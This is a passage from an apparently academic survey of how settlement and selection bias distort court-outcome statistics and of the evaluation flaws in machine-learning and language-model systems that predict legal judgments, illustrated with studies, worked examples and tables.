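Supreme Court cases avoid the coding problem, because nearly every argued case ends in a published decision to reverse or affirm the lower court. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) used them to test the selection hypothesis directly. Its "Experience Model" is Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, trained further on the Court's cases from its 2010 to 2023 terms. The model uses the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript to estimate the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. Stiglitz then simulated the nine votes many times to estimate the probability that the Court would reverse.

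The test used the 56 cases of the term that began in October 2024, none of which were in the training data. The table compares the model with some alternatives for the same term.

| Forecaster | Cases correct | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experience Model | 82% | 74% |
| Crowd of human forecasters | 76% | 81% |
| Always predicting reversal | 73% | 65% |
| Experience Model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |

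The human forecasters had some advantages, since they could read commentary and change their predictions until the decision came out. The model predicted 46 cases correctly, only five more than it would have by always predicting reversal. With so few cases, a model with a true accuracy anywhere between about 70% and 90% could easily have scored 82%.

For a test of selection, the model's probabilities matter more than its accuracy score. Stiglitz checked them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a reversal, 0 for an affirmance), where lower is better. The model scored 0.16 on cases. Giving every case the historical chance of reversal, about two in three, would have scored about 0.20. The model's forecasts therefore contained some information about individual cases, but not a great deal.

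The average forecast of reversal was 0.65. Most forecasts were between 0.5 and 0.8, and very few cases looked like a sure loss for either side. Stiglitz concludes that this largely supports Priest and Klein, with an adjustment for the Court's tendency to take cases it wants to reverse. Criminal procedure cases had the lowest average forecast, 0.54. Stiglitz suggests that defendants facing prison may pursue weaker claims, which would fit the asymmetric stakes hypothesis, but there were only ten such cases.

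The model's mistakes are a reason for caution about its middling forecasts. It correctly predicted seven of the 15 affirmances, but only one of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz thinks that when the model finds only a weak signal in the documents, it relies on the fact that the Court usually reverses. That is sensible for a forecaster, but it means that some forecasts of around 0.6 reflect how little the model could infer. Nine justices from across the political spectrum agreed on the six unanimous affirmances, and a specialist lawyer might have predicted some of them. The human crowd was no better than the model at predicting unanimous decisions overall, so many of them must have been hard to foresee. The model was also right every time it was at least 75% confident. A calibrated forecaster would normally get a few of those wrong, so some of the cases may have been clearer than their forecasts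 implied.

A high score can also come from knowledge that has little to do with the merits of a dispute. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose language models on every case argued in the following term. They found that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment, and that the models predicted ideological splits too often. Stiglitz's model was most accurate on the 6–3 decisions and on those issued in June, which often divide the justices along familiar lines. Those cases reached a ruling even though their outcomes were fairly predictable, perhaps because the parties wanted a legal rule more than money and so were not tempted by the savings from settling.

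### A second selection by the Court

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all the cases it hears, so it is a difficult place to test a theory about which disputes parties choose to litigate. A losing party asks for review by filing a petition, and the justices decide whether to hear the case. The *Harvard Law Review*'s annual count, *The Statistics* (2025), shows that the Court considered 4,021 petitions in the October 2024 term and granted 68, or 1.7%. It granted 4.7% of petitions from parties who paid the filing fee and 0.2% of those from people who could not afford it. In 44 of the 59 granted cases that it decided with full opinions, the Court reversed the lower court's ruling or vacated it (cancelled it, usually so that the lower court can reconsider).

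The side that asked the Supreme Court for review has historically won at least 66% of the time, according to Feldman's *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (2026). One theory is that justices gain more by overturning a decision than by upholding it. Stiglitz's average forecast of 0.65 nearly matches the historical rate. This is consistent with the cases being close and the Court leaning towards reversal, but the same average would be expected from a model that had learned little beyond the historical rate.

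The Court's choices could also explain the shortage of sure losers. A hopeless petition is very likely to be among the 98% that the justices turn down, so it would be missing from the 56 cases even if no party had ever settled. The results show that the cases the Court hears are mostly uncertain, at least to this model. They don't show how much of that uncertainty comes from settlement, the part Priest and Klein were trying to explain. Many of the parties were also unlike a van company and an injured driver. Of the 47 civil cases from lower federal courts, 34 involved federal, state or local government litigation, where neither side may want a payment to end the dispute.

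Another difficulty is that Stiglitz's model uses transcripts of the oral argument, which takes place long after the parties have decided to keep litigating and the Court has agreed to hear the case. The parties made their decisions without knowing what the justices would ask. Without the transcripts, the model did slightly worse than always predicting reversal, so it has not yet been shown to estimate the chances the parties faced when they could still have settled.

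Stiglitz proposes a better design, which would use a similar model to forecast both the cases that reached the Supreme Court and those that ended in the courts of appeals. The second group is large. The Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) counts 41,824 new appeals in a single year. More lopsided forecasts for the cases that ended in the courts of appeals would be evidence that the parties and the justices together select which cases reach the Supreme Court. The model could use only information that exists for every appeal, which excludes the oral arguments before the justices.

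## What the missing disputes do to an estimate and what can be corrected

An outcome predictor learns from cases that courts decided, but lawyers also want forecasts for disputes that will probably never reach judgment. The quality of those forecasts depends on which disputes are missing from the training data and what the data include about the decided cases.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 injury claims against van companies, the plaintiff would be certain to win 100 in court, certain to lose 700, and have an even chance in the other 200. Most of the claims with a certain outcome settle or are dropped, so courts decide only 5% of them, compared with half of the even ones.

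| Group | Disputes | Plaintiff wins if courts decided them all | Disputes decided | Plaintiff wins among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure wins | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Sure losses | 700 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Even | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 140 | 55 (39%) |

If the training data record each dispute's group, a model can correctly learn plaintiffs' chances of winning in each group (100%, 0% and 50%) from the 140 judgments, even though 86% of the disputes are missing. Without the group, the model estimates that every plaintiff has a 39% chance, almost double the true average.

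The usual test wouldn't expose the error. Developers check the forecasts against judgments they held back, and plaintiffs win 39% of those too, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. That forecast is right for a plaintiff if all anyone knows is that a court will decide her case, but wrong for a new client, whose case may never reach judgment.

### Seen and unseen features

*Selection on seen features* means that, among disputes whose records look the same to the model, the ones that courts decide are a fair sample. *Selection on unseen features* means that decided disputes have a different chance of success from undecided ones whose records look the same. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) illustrates the same distinction with a model that estimates a tumour's volume from a scan. If researchers discard blurry scans, the relation between scan and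 volume stays valid in the scans they keep. If a scan's chance of being kept depends on the tumour's volume, even among scans that look alike, the model learns a distorted relation.

With most real legal data, a model would have only partial information about which group a dispute belongs to. Suppose the file shows only whether the police blamed the van's driver, and that they did so in all the sure wins, none of the sure losses and half of the even disputes. Where the police blamed the driver, plaintiffs would win 75% of all disputes, but they win only 55% of the decided ones (30 of 55). Where the police didn't blame the driver, plaintiffs would win 6% of all disputes, but they win 29% of the decided ones. The police report helps the model tell strong claims from weak ones, but the model still underestimates the strong claims and overestimates the weak ones.

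Selection on unseen features is probably normal in litigation. If trials happen because one side has private information, as in Bebchuk's model, then whether a dispute settles depends on a fact the other side doesn't know, and that fact is unlikely to appear in an early court filing.

### Reweighting the judgments

The simplest correction is to weight each judgment by the inverse of the chance that a court would decide a dispute like it. Courts decide one in 20 clear disputes and half of the even ones, so each judgment in a clear dispute counts 20 times and each judgment in an even dispute counts twice. The five sure wins then stand for 100 disputes, the 35 sure losses for 700 and the 100 even ones for 200. Plaintiffs win the 100 sure wins and half of the 200 even disputes, or 200 out of 1,000, which is the correct 20%.

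Reweighting works only if the data record whatever determines which disputes reach judgment. If the data include only the police report, reweighting moves the estimate from 39% to 34%, and most of the error remains. The researcher must also know how many disputes of each kind went undecided, but not how they would have ended.

Reweighting also requires that every kind of dispute has some chance of reaching judgment, which statisticians call *overlap*. If all the sure wins settled, no judgments could represent them, and reweighting would give 100 wins out of 900 disputes, or 11%. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga and colleagues argued that when the people making the choice are themselves predicting the outcome, researchers can't assume that every case has a real chance of a known result. An insurer that pays every claim it expects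 to lose is an example.

Their remedy is to treat consistent choices by experts as information. If insurers always pay a certain kind of claim, a developer could record those claims as wins for the plaintiff, which in this example would bring the estimate back to 20%. But insurers may also pay small claims routinely because defending them costs more than paying them, and recording those as wins would be a mistake.

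### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman published the best-known correction for selection on unseen features in 1979. It uses one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone observes it. The manual entry for Stata's *heckman*, a command in a statistics program, writes them in a form that needs little change for court awards:

award = xβ + u₁

a court decides the case only if zγ + u₂ > 0

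Here x stands for the recorded features that affect the award, such as lost wages, and z for those that affect whether a court decides the case. The method estimates the weights β and γ. Everything unrecorded goes into u₁ and u₂, which follow bell curves with standard deviations of σ and 1. Their correlation is ρ. If ρ is zero, an ordinary regression on decided cases works. If it is positive, the unrecorded things that get a case decided also raise the award, so decided cases have higher awards than their records would suggest. The average among them is

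xβ + ρσm, where m = φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to its left. The quantity m is small for cases that were almost certain to reach judgment and large for unlikely ones. It is 0.11 for a case with a 95% chance of a decision, 0.80 at 50% and 2.06 at 5%. If ρσ were $10,000, awards in cases with a 5% chance of a decision would be about $20,600 too high on average.

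The researcher first uses all disputes, decided or not, to estimate each one's chance of a decision, and calculates m from it. They then regress the awards in decided cases on x and m. The coefficient on m estimates ρσ, and the estimate of β is free of the selection effect if the assumptions hold. Stata has a related command for yes-or-no outcomes, such as who won.

The method needs data on the disputes that settled, but not on how a court would have decided them. Hylton and Kim (2023) point out in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations* that such data are rarely available outside a few areas like medical malpractice. New York's closing statements are another exception. Federal dockets could support the first step, but they cover only disputes that became lawsuits and include few facts about each.

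The correction also needs a feature that affects whether a court decides the case but not the award. Stata's manual illustrates this with women's wages, which researchers see only for women who work. The number of children at home may affect whether a woman works without affecting the wage an employer would offer her. Without such a feature, the correction depends entirely on the assumed bell curves, and the manual warns that it would be "difficult for anyone to take such results seriously". In litigation, a long queue for trial might work, since delay could push the parties to settle. But delay also makes witnesses forget, which could change the result.

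Heckman's method uses a single correlation ρ, so a case's chance of reaching judgment can only rise, or only fall, as its unrecorded strength increases. That suits a model in which defendants know the facts and settle the cases they would lose. The method can't represent the pattern in the 1,000 disputes, where the chance rises from 5% for sure losses to 50% for even cases and falls back to 5% for sure wins, as Priest and Klein would predict.

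Even when the assumptions are true, the results can be unstable. The manual includes a simulated data set of 150 observations that satisfies them exactly, but the program's default method returns a ρ of 1, a perfect correlation that makes the estimates unusable. Other random draws from the same process do not have this problem.

### Using court opinions alone

Hylton and Kim proposed a correction that needs no data on settled cases. Their condition for an appeal to go all the way to a ruling is Priest and Klein's trial condition, without the settlement costs and rearranged to show how large the award must be:

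J > (Cp + Cd)/(Pp − Pd)

J is again the award, but the costs and estimates are now for the appeal. If the appeal costs each side $15,000 and the two sides' estimates differ by 30 percentage points, the threshold is $100,000, and a dispute over a smaller award settles. The awards in appellate opinions would then be higher than is typical. Gaps between groups would also look smaller than they are, because in a group with low awards only the unusually high ones would exceed the threshold.

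Nobody records the threshold, so Hylton and Kim estimate it alongside the award. They use the number of lawyers and the length of the opinion as proxies for costs. For the parties' optimism, they use whether the defendant was liable for its own fault or someone else's, whether anyone accused the dead person of fault, and whether the plaintiff won at trial. They then look for the values that make the observed awards most likely, given that each award must have exceeded its threshold.

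Hylton and Kim tried the correction on 136 Louisiana appellate decisions from 1901 to 1950 in suits over deaths. An ordinary regression found that the families of white victims received $4,006 more than the families of Black victims, after allowing for wages, occupation and whether a widow with children was suing. With the correction the gap was $6,152, in a sample where the average award was $6,872. The correction should widen the gap if courts awarded less to Black families and the smallest awards never reached an opinion. But the corrected estimate is imprecise. Only about 21 of the victims were Black, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $3,800 to $8,500, which includes the uncorrected figure. Hylton and Kim describe the application as largely a "proof of concept".

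The method depends on small disputes settling more often, as they did in Lederman's Tax Court study. In New York, settled and decided claims involved similar sums, so the method may have little to correct. It also assumes bell curves and parties who think only about the current stage of the case. Parties who looked ahead and expected to settle after the trial verdict would save money by settling before it. So far the method corrects the size of awards but not the plaintiff's chance of winning, so it couldn't correct the 39%.

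### Bounds that assume nothing

Another approach is to report the full range of values consistent with the data, as Lahav did for the hypothetical judge whose true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) gives the general formula. For the 1,000 disputes, the plaintiff win rate could be as low as 5.5%, if plaintiffs would have lost all 860 undecided disputes, or as high as 91.5%, if they would have won them all.

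The range is always as wide as the share of disputes that went undecided, here 86 points, and collecting more judgments of the same kind doesn't narrow it. The method is therefore far more useful in courts that decide a large share of their cases. In Taiwan, if a quarter of lawsuits settled and plaintiffs won 85% of the rest, they would have won between 64% and 89% of all lawsuits. In the US federal courts, where roughly 10% of lawsuits end in a ruling on who wins, the range would be about 90 points wide.

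Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. If a researcher assumes that plaintiffs would have won the undecided disputes no more often than the decided ones, the range shrinks to between 5.5% and 39%, which contains the true 20%. But a researcher who had read the malpractice studies, in which the stronger claims settled, might assume the opposite and get a range of 39% to 91.5%, which excludes the true rate. That researcher would be wrongly applying a finding about settled claims to all 860 undecided disputes, many of which plaintiffs dropped.

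### What bail researchers can do

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem mostly with bail decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial instead of releasing him, no one finds out whether he would have come back to court. The judge's decision may also depend on something the data don't record, such as the defendant's manner in the courtroom.

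Bail researchers have an advantage because courts often assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss court. A lenient judge releases 90 of another 100 and 18 miss court. If every defendant had been released, between 12% and 52% of the strict judge's defendants would have missed court, and between 18% and 28% of the lenient judge's. Because the defendants were assigned at random, the underlying rate should be the same for both groups, apart from sampling error, so the narrower range applies to both.

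Researchers can also use the lenient judge's cases to test an algorithm. The algorithm picks the 30 riskiest of the 90 released defendants, and the researchers treat those 30 as if they had stayed in jail. That leaves 60, as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers know which of them missed court. If fewer than 12 did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) sets out what this method requires. The judges must differ in how often they release people. The choice of judge must be unrelated to defendants' unrecorded traits and to what they would do if released. The recorded outcome must depend only on whether the judge released the defendant and what the defendant then did. Even then, the data give only a range for the rate. An exact rate requires a further assumption, such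 as that all judges respond to unrecorded traits in the same way, and Chen and colleagues think such assumptions are often implausible. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for comparisons of algorithms with human judges. It derives ranges when judges know more than the data record, and exact answers only when selection depends on recorded features alone and every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome recorded.

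Chen and colleagues tested several methods on 10,459 home loans whose repayment history was known. They simulated ten loan officers who approved or refused each loan partly based on a hidden variable, then deleted the outcomes of the refused loans. Reweighting on the recorded features did about as well as no correction. The best method trained a model to keep its error low in the worst case the ranges allowed, and its advantage grew as the hidden variable mattered more.

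### Whether settlement offers anything similar

Many courts also assign lawsuits to judges at random, and judges differ in how many of their cases settle, as the Tax Court study found. But a trial judge also affects who wins. If our driver's case goes to a judge with a reputation for favouring defendants, the driver may settle for that reason, and she would also have been more likely to lose at trial. Comparing judges would then mix up how often their cases settle with how they rule. In bail cases, by contrast, whether a defendant comes back to court is mostly up to him.

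A better counterpart would be someone who influences settlement but has no say in the ruling. A court-appointed mediator might qualify if the court assigned mediators at random and barred them from telling the judge what they heard. So might an insurer's claims adjusters, if the insurer assigned claims in rotation and some adjusters were readier to pay than others. Van-accident claims that one adjuster settled would then resemble claims that another let go to trial, and the trial outcomes would indicate how the settled claims would have ended. Insurers would have to share their records.

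Without a correction, selection bias can get worse when a model helps choose the cases it later learns from. A law firm that used an outcome predictor to pick clients would only learn the results of the claims it took. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example that can be applied to such a firm. Suppose every claim would win, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it makes the rarer type look stronger and the common type weaker. The firm takes only the rarer type, wins every time and retrains the model on those wins. The number rises to its maximum, and the model rates the other 90% of claims as weak as its settings allow. If all the outcomes had been known, the best setting would have been 50% for both types.

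A less rigid model would not be forced into this error, but it would still have no evidence about the 90%. The damage occurs even if forecasts don't affect the disputes, though they may if parties settle because of them. Valdrighi and colleagues correct for the missing outcomes by training on real outcomes where they exist and on a worst case within known limits elsewhere. In their simulation of a lender, this performed nearly as well as training with every outcome known.

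### Finding out how settled disputes would have ended

Developers can also fill in the missing outcomes with estimates. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways to do this for defendants whom judges kept in jail, and notes that all such methods depend on assumptions nobody can verify.

Alternatively, experts can estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses this approach for predictions about recovery after a cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions can make it impossible to know whether a patient would have recovered. It scores a model against actual outcomes when these are certain, and otherwise against experts' estimates of what would have happened. Studdert and Mello's reviewers did something similar for malpractice claims.

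A review of this kind could be small if the researcher picked the files at random. In the 1,000 disputes, plaintiffs would have won 145 of the 860 undecided ones, or 17%. If experts read 100 of those files and judged them as a court would, the estimate for all disputes would be about 20%, give or take 6 points, which is much narrower than a range of 5.5% to 91.5%. A researcher with a limited budget might do better by choosing which kinds of file to review. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which is about the risk of rare but severe errors, ranks groups of cases by how much uncertainty each new outcome would remove for its cost.

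But the experts would have to predict court decisions accurately. If they overestimated plaintiffs' chances by 10 points, the estimate for all 1,000 disputes would be almost 9 points too high, and reading more files would not reduce that error.

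## Experiments on models trained to predict judgments

Correcting for missing disputes helps only if models can forecast decided cases, and many published models' scores are poor evidence that they can. Researchers often discuss three separate faults together. The first is a *leaked outcome*, which is information in the model's input that exists only because the court has already ruled. If the file on our injured driver contains "the claimant failed to show that the van was speeding", a model can work out who won without knowing any law. The second is a *shortcut*, a feature that appears more often with one outcome in the data but has no bearing on who should win, such as which side's evidence a document lists last. The third is the selection effect.

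Testing a model on held-back judgments does not reveal leaks, shortcuts or selection bias, because the held-back judgments have the same faults as the training judgments.

### Facts written after the ruling

Most experiments give the model the part of a judgment that sets out the facts. Suppose our driver claims that the van was doing 40 mph and the company claims 28. The judge decides whom to believe and writes that the van was doing about 38 in a 30 mph zone. A model given this sentence no longer has to predict whom the judge will believe, which is the hardest part of the forecast. Judges also choose which facts to include. Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023), in *The Law and NLP*, a review of research on language processing in law, point out that judges typically write this account with an outcome in mind.

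Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used information that was available before the decision. Another three may have done so, but their data are private. Most of the rest classified cases that had already been decided, using text from the decision itself.

Scores from that period were often above 90%. A 2017 study reported 99% accuracy for French courts, and a 2022 study reported 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. Those figures are now only of historical interest, and the economic models give another reason to doubt them. If a good share of decided cases are close, nobody should be able to predict 98% of the outcomes correctly.

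Medvedeva and McBride also describe a 2021 experiment that shows how large the inflation can be. It measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model's predictions of an outcome are correct with how many of the real instances it finds. The best model scored 0.92 on facts from the European Court's final judgments, but only 0.64 on the facts that the court published shortly after receiving the complaint. Some of that drop may not be due to inflation, since an early summary can also lack facts that legitimately affected the ruling.

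The other text-based studies with suitable data had similarly modest accuracy, reaching 61% from complaints, 67% from plaintiffs' claims, and 65% to 75% from the European Court's early summaries. These studies avoid leaked outcomes, but selection still affects their data. The European Court writes those summaries for only some of the applications it accepts, so a model trained on them has no examples of applications the court turned away.

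Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* that tests should resemble a system's intended use. They add in a 2024 version of the paper that legal tasks are harder to evaluate when the right answer is unclear or the relevant information is hard to observe. By that standard, forecasting how a court would have decided a settled dispute is one of the hardest tasks to evaluate, because nobody observes the answer.

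They also warn about *contamination*, where a language model has read the test material during training. GPT-4 could solve most of the programming problems published before its training data ended, but not the later ones. With judgments, a contaminated model can recall the outcome even when the input doesn't reveal it. Testing on cases decided after the model was trained avoids this, and Stiglitz did so with Supreme Court cases.

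*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) still uses the older design. Saka tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the fact paragraphs of 1,000 European human rights cases from public benchmarks. Even with the facts already written up for them, the models gave probabilities that missed the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average, a calibration error of about 0.16. When Saka combined the models' estimates for each fact using standard formulas for weighing evidence, the error rose to about 0.46.

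### Phrases that give the result away

Researchers often have only finished judgments to work with, and the text of a judgment can reveal the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these leaks can be removed. It used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. For each claim, language models wrote the input, which was a few words describing the claim and a short summary of the facts. The models were told to leave the outcome out of the summaries, but at least one of two human annotators still found it revealed in 26% of the test claims.

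The most informative model counted three-word phrases and gave each a weight. It used 5,000 phrases, and Watson and colleagues had a language model pick out 200 that seemed to reveal the result. They then ran the phrase-counting model with and without those 200 phrases on 1,128 claims whose outcomes a human expert had labelled as a win, a loss or something else. The scores in the table are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

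| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| 200 phrases deleted from the test claims only | 60.9 |
| 200 phrases deleted before training | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 phrases | 56.1 |
| Employment-law specialists with the same summaries | about 51 |

The 200 phrases were enough to beat the human specialists, but deleting them barely changed the score, so some of the remaining phrases evidently carried much of the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can use judgments for training if they check them for leaks. In a test of this size, chance could account for much of the drops of 1.4 and 0.7 points.

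How much this experiment shows depends on how well the 200 phrases identify leaks. "Claimant failed to", one of the strongest signs of a loss, is clearly a leak. But "unauthorised deduction from", one of the strongest signs of a win, is also part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, and such claims may succeed more often. When a law professor and a doctoral student checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed on 73%, while the language model agreed with the professor on only 53%. The list probably includes harmless phrases and misses some real leaks, so removing every leak could reduce performance more than the experiment suggests.

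The labels also count settled and withdrawn claims as losses, as the labels of Lera and colleagues probably did with many American settlements. Deleting phrases would not correct this problem.

Some shortcuts reveal nothing about the ruling, so a search for phrases that reveal the outcome would miss them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, examined Legal-BERT, an older language model trained on legal text. The parts of the text that most influenced its predictions were mainly punctuation marks and function words such as "the" and "of", and a small edit that left the meaning essentially the same could reverse a prediction.

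### Criminal cases without acquittals

In criminal cases, models tend to predict guilty verdicts for innocent defendants, an error researchers call *guilty bias*. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the public Chinese data sets for predicting criminal judgments contained only guilty verdicts. DISC-LawLLM, a legal model trained partly on such data, correctly predicted 61% of the guilty cases in the paper's test and none of the innocent ones.

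To make up for the missing acquittals, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite half of their cases so that the defendant was innocent. People then checked the results. In an illegal logging case, for example, the model could cut the amount of timber to below the legal threshold. In other cases, it added self-defence or made the defendant too young to be held responsible. A small general model trained on the mixture was right in up to 87% of similar test cases, compared with 30% before.

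That success did not carry over to real acquittals. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, 2,121 of them acquittals. A model trained on the invented acquittals convicted 83% of the innocent defendants and only 50% of the guilty ones. It had apparently learned the shortcut of recognising artificial signs of innocence in the rewritten stories, one of which has a husband choking his wife to stop her from jumping off a building.

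#### Where the acquittals go

Acquittals can be missing because prosecutors drop cases they expect to lose, and today a dropped case leaves no judgment. The medieval prosecutors in Klerman's study also dropped most of their weak cases.

Plea bargaining, the criminal counterpart of settlement, also removes cases from trial. The prosecutor offers a lighter charge or sentence in return for a guilty plea, and both sides avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Most convictions in the United States result from plea bargains.

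Suppose 100 defendants each face ten years if convicted, and the prosecutor offers all of them five years. Eighty have a 90% chance of being convicted at trial, and 20 have a 30% chance. If they care only about the expected number of years, the 80 accept and the 20 go to trial, where 6 are convicted. The conviction rate at trial is 30%, although it would have been 78% if everyone had gone to trial. This is the same sorting as in Bebchuk's model of settlement.

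A guilty plea leaves a conviction in the record, unlike a civil settlement, which produces no winner. The data would show 86 convictions and 14 acquittals, and a court would have acquitted about 8 of the people who pleaded guilty. If the prosecutor had dropped the 20 weak cases instead, the data would show 80 convictions and no acquittals. Nobody contests the prosecution's account of the facts when a defendant pleads guilty, so plea cases can also add to the one-sided descriptions that models learn from.

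#### One-sided accounts

Jeong and Lee argue that guilty bias comes not only from the shortage of acquittals but also from the texts, whose descriptions of the facts mostly follow the prosecution's version. Their remedy needs no training. A language model gives an initial view as judge, argues for the defence, and then decides again as judge. It follows these steps to decide whether the defendant's conduct fits the definition of the crime, whether it was justified, and whether the defendant was responsible. The table gives the results on the Korean cases for three small general models, each compared with the same model answering structured questions without arguing for the defence.

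| Model | Innocent defendants convicted, without and with lawyer | Guilty defendants acquitted, without and with lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 84% → 17% | 10% → 31% |
| Gemma | 90% → 30% | 1% → 36% |
| Llama | 37% → 46% | 45% → 19% |

The lawyer made Qwen and Gemma convict fewer innocent defendants but acquit many more guilty ones. It had the opposite effect on Llama. In a court where 30 of 1,000 defendants should be acquitted, the lawyer would reduce Qwen's wrongful convictions from about 25 to 5 but raise its wrongful acquittals from about 97 to 304. Jeong and Lee accept that trade because they consider a false conviction worse. They also acknowledge that the lawyer mostly shifts the model's threshold for convicting and doesn't improve its reasoning.

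Neither study measures how much of the bias comes from missing cases and how much from one-sided accounts. The general models weren't specially trained on guilty verdicts, so gaps in the legal data sets can't fully explain their errors, which is some evidence that one-sided accounts contribute. But the errors also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. On the rewritten Chinese cases, Qwen judged 30% of innocent defendants guilty when asked directly and 53% when asked through structured questions.

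Researchers could separate the two causes by training one copy of a model with acquittals and one without, then testing both on a prosecution account and a balanced account of the same cases. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) uses part of this design, with 20 language models acting as simulated jurors on 500 invented cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. No prosecutor chose those cases, so a difference between the two versions would come from the defendant's statement. The cases leave room for disagreement, since the most common verdict on a case received only 64.5% of the predictions on average.

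### Predicting from evidence

When the parties in a civil case are deciding whether to settle, they have some of the evidence but not the judge's findings. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could predict the ruling starting from the evidence. In our driver's case, the model would get her claim and a list of items such as photographs and witness statements, predict the facts the judge will find, and then predict the ruling from those facts.

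The study used 657 Chinese civil cases of ten common types, including unpaid wages, leases and injuries. Each of the plaintiff's claims could succeed fully, succeed partly or fail. Always predicting the most common outcome would be right 39% of the time.

| Input | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average of four general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 50.7% | 50.8% | 46.7% |
| Evidence and predicted facts | 51.5% | 52.6% | 48.2% |
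| Facts found by the court | 55.8% | 56.4% | 50.5% |

The general models scored 3.7 points lower on average without the court's findings, and having them predict the facts first recovered just over a third of that loss. The drop was much smaller than in the European experiment. One possible reason is that this experiment did not train the models on the judgments, so they had less opportunity to learn which phrases go with which result. Another is that the evidence lists came from the judgments. A judge who already knows the result may describe the winning side's documents more fully, so the evidence-only scores may still be higher than the models would achieve in a real dispute.

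The general models did much better when the defendant had submitted no evidence. With predicted facts, their average accuracy was 54% in those cases and 44% in cases where both sides had submitted evidence. A test set with many uncontested claims can therefore make a model look more useful than it would be in contested cases.

### Do language models favour plaintiffs?

The same experiment gives some evidence on whether language models are too optimistic about plaintiffs. Among the cases where both sides submitted evidence, plaintiffs won everything in 17%, lost everything in 17% and won in part in the rest. On the same cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a complete win in about 40% and GPT-4o predicted a complete loss in about 29%, so the two models did not share a lean towards plaintiffs or defendants. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

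Claude predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 2% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 18% when the defendant's came last. The items were the same in both versions, which makes this one of the clearest demonstrations of a shortcut in this research.

Newer models may lean towards whoever is asking. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on simulated clients built from 461 Chinese and American court opinions. Legal experts wrote one version of each case as the client believed it and another as the court found it, and about two thirds of the facts were in dispute. Each model interviewed the clients and wrote a legal memo. The best, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. A recurring fault was accepting the client's unverified story and basing a favourable analysis on it. The models didn't have to estimate the probability of winning,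 but a model with this fault would probably be too optimistic whether our driver or the van company was asking.

Outcome predictors can also predict too few plaintiff wins. The model in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, which forecasts from filings, was right 77% of the time when it predicted a plaintiff win, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won. It therefore predicted about half as many wins as there were. Its probabilities weren't necessarily too low, because a case with a 40% chance of a plaintiff win and a 45% chance of settlement counts as a predicted settlement.

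All these comparisons use decided cases as the standard, except that the last also uses settlements. If the strongest claims in a field usually settle, a language model that seems too optimistic when compared with judgments could be about right for the average person who asks it for advice.

### Which experiment isolates which fault

An experiment can isolate a fault only if it changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to this.

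| Comparison | What changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| European cases: final facts or early summaries | When the court wrote the facts, and how complete they are | Leaked outcomes, mixed with missing information |
| UK tribunal claims: with or without 200 phrases | The phrases that the researchers flagged | Leaked outcomes that those phrases contain |
| Chinese civil cases: plaintiff's or defendant's evidence last | The order of the evidence | A shortcut |
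| Criminal cases: invented or real acquittals | How the innocent cases arose, and the country | A shortcut, mixed with differences between courts |

None of these experiments isolates selection by settlement. The closest is the work on guilty verdicts, which shows what can happen when a whole kind of outcome is missing from the training data. But the rewritten cases are invented, and the Korean acquittals come from cases that prosecutors chose to pursue, so neither set includes cases that prosecutors dropped.

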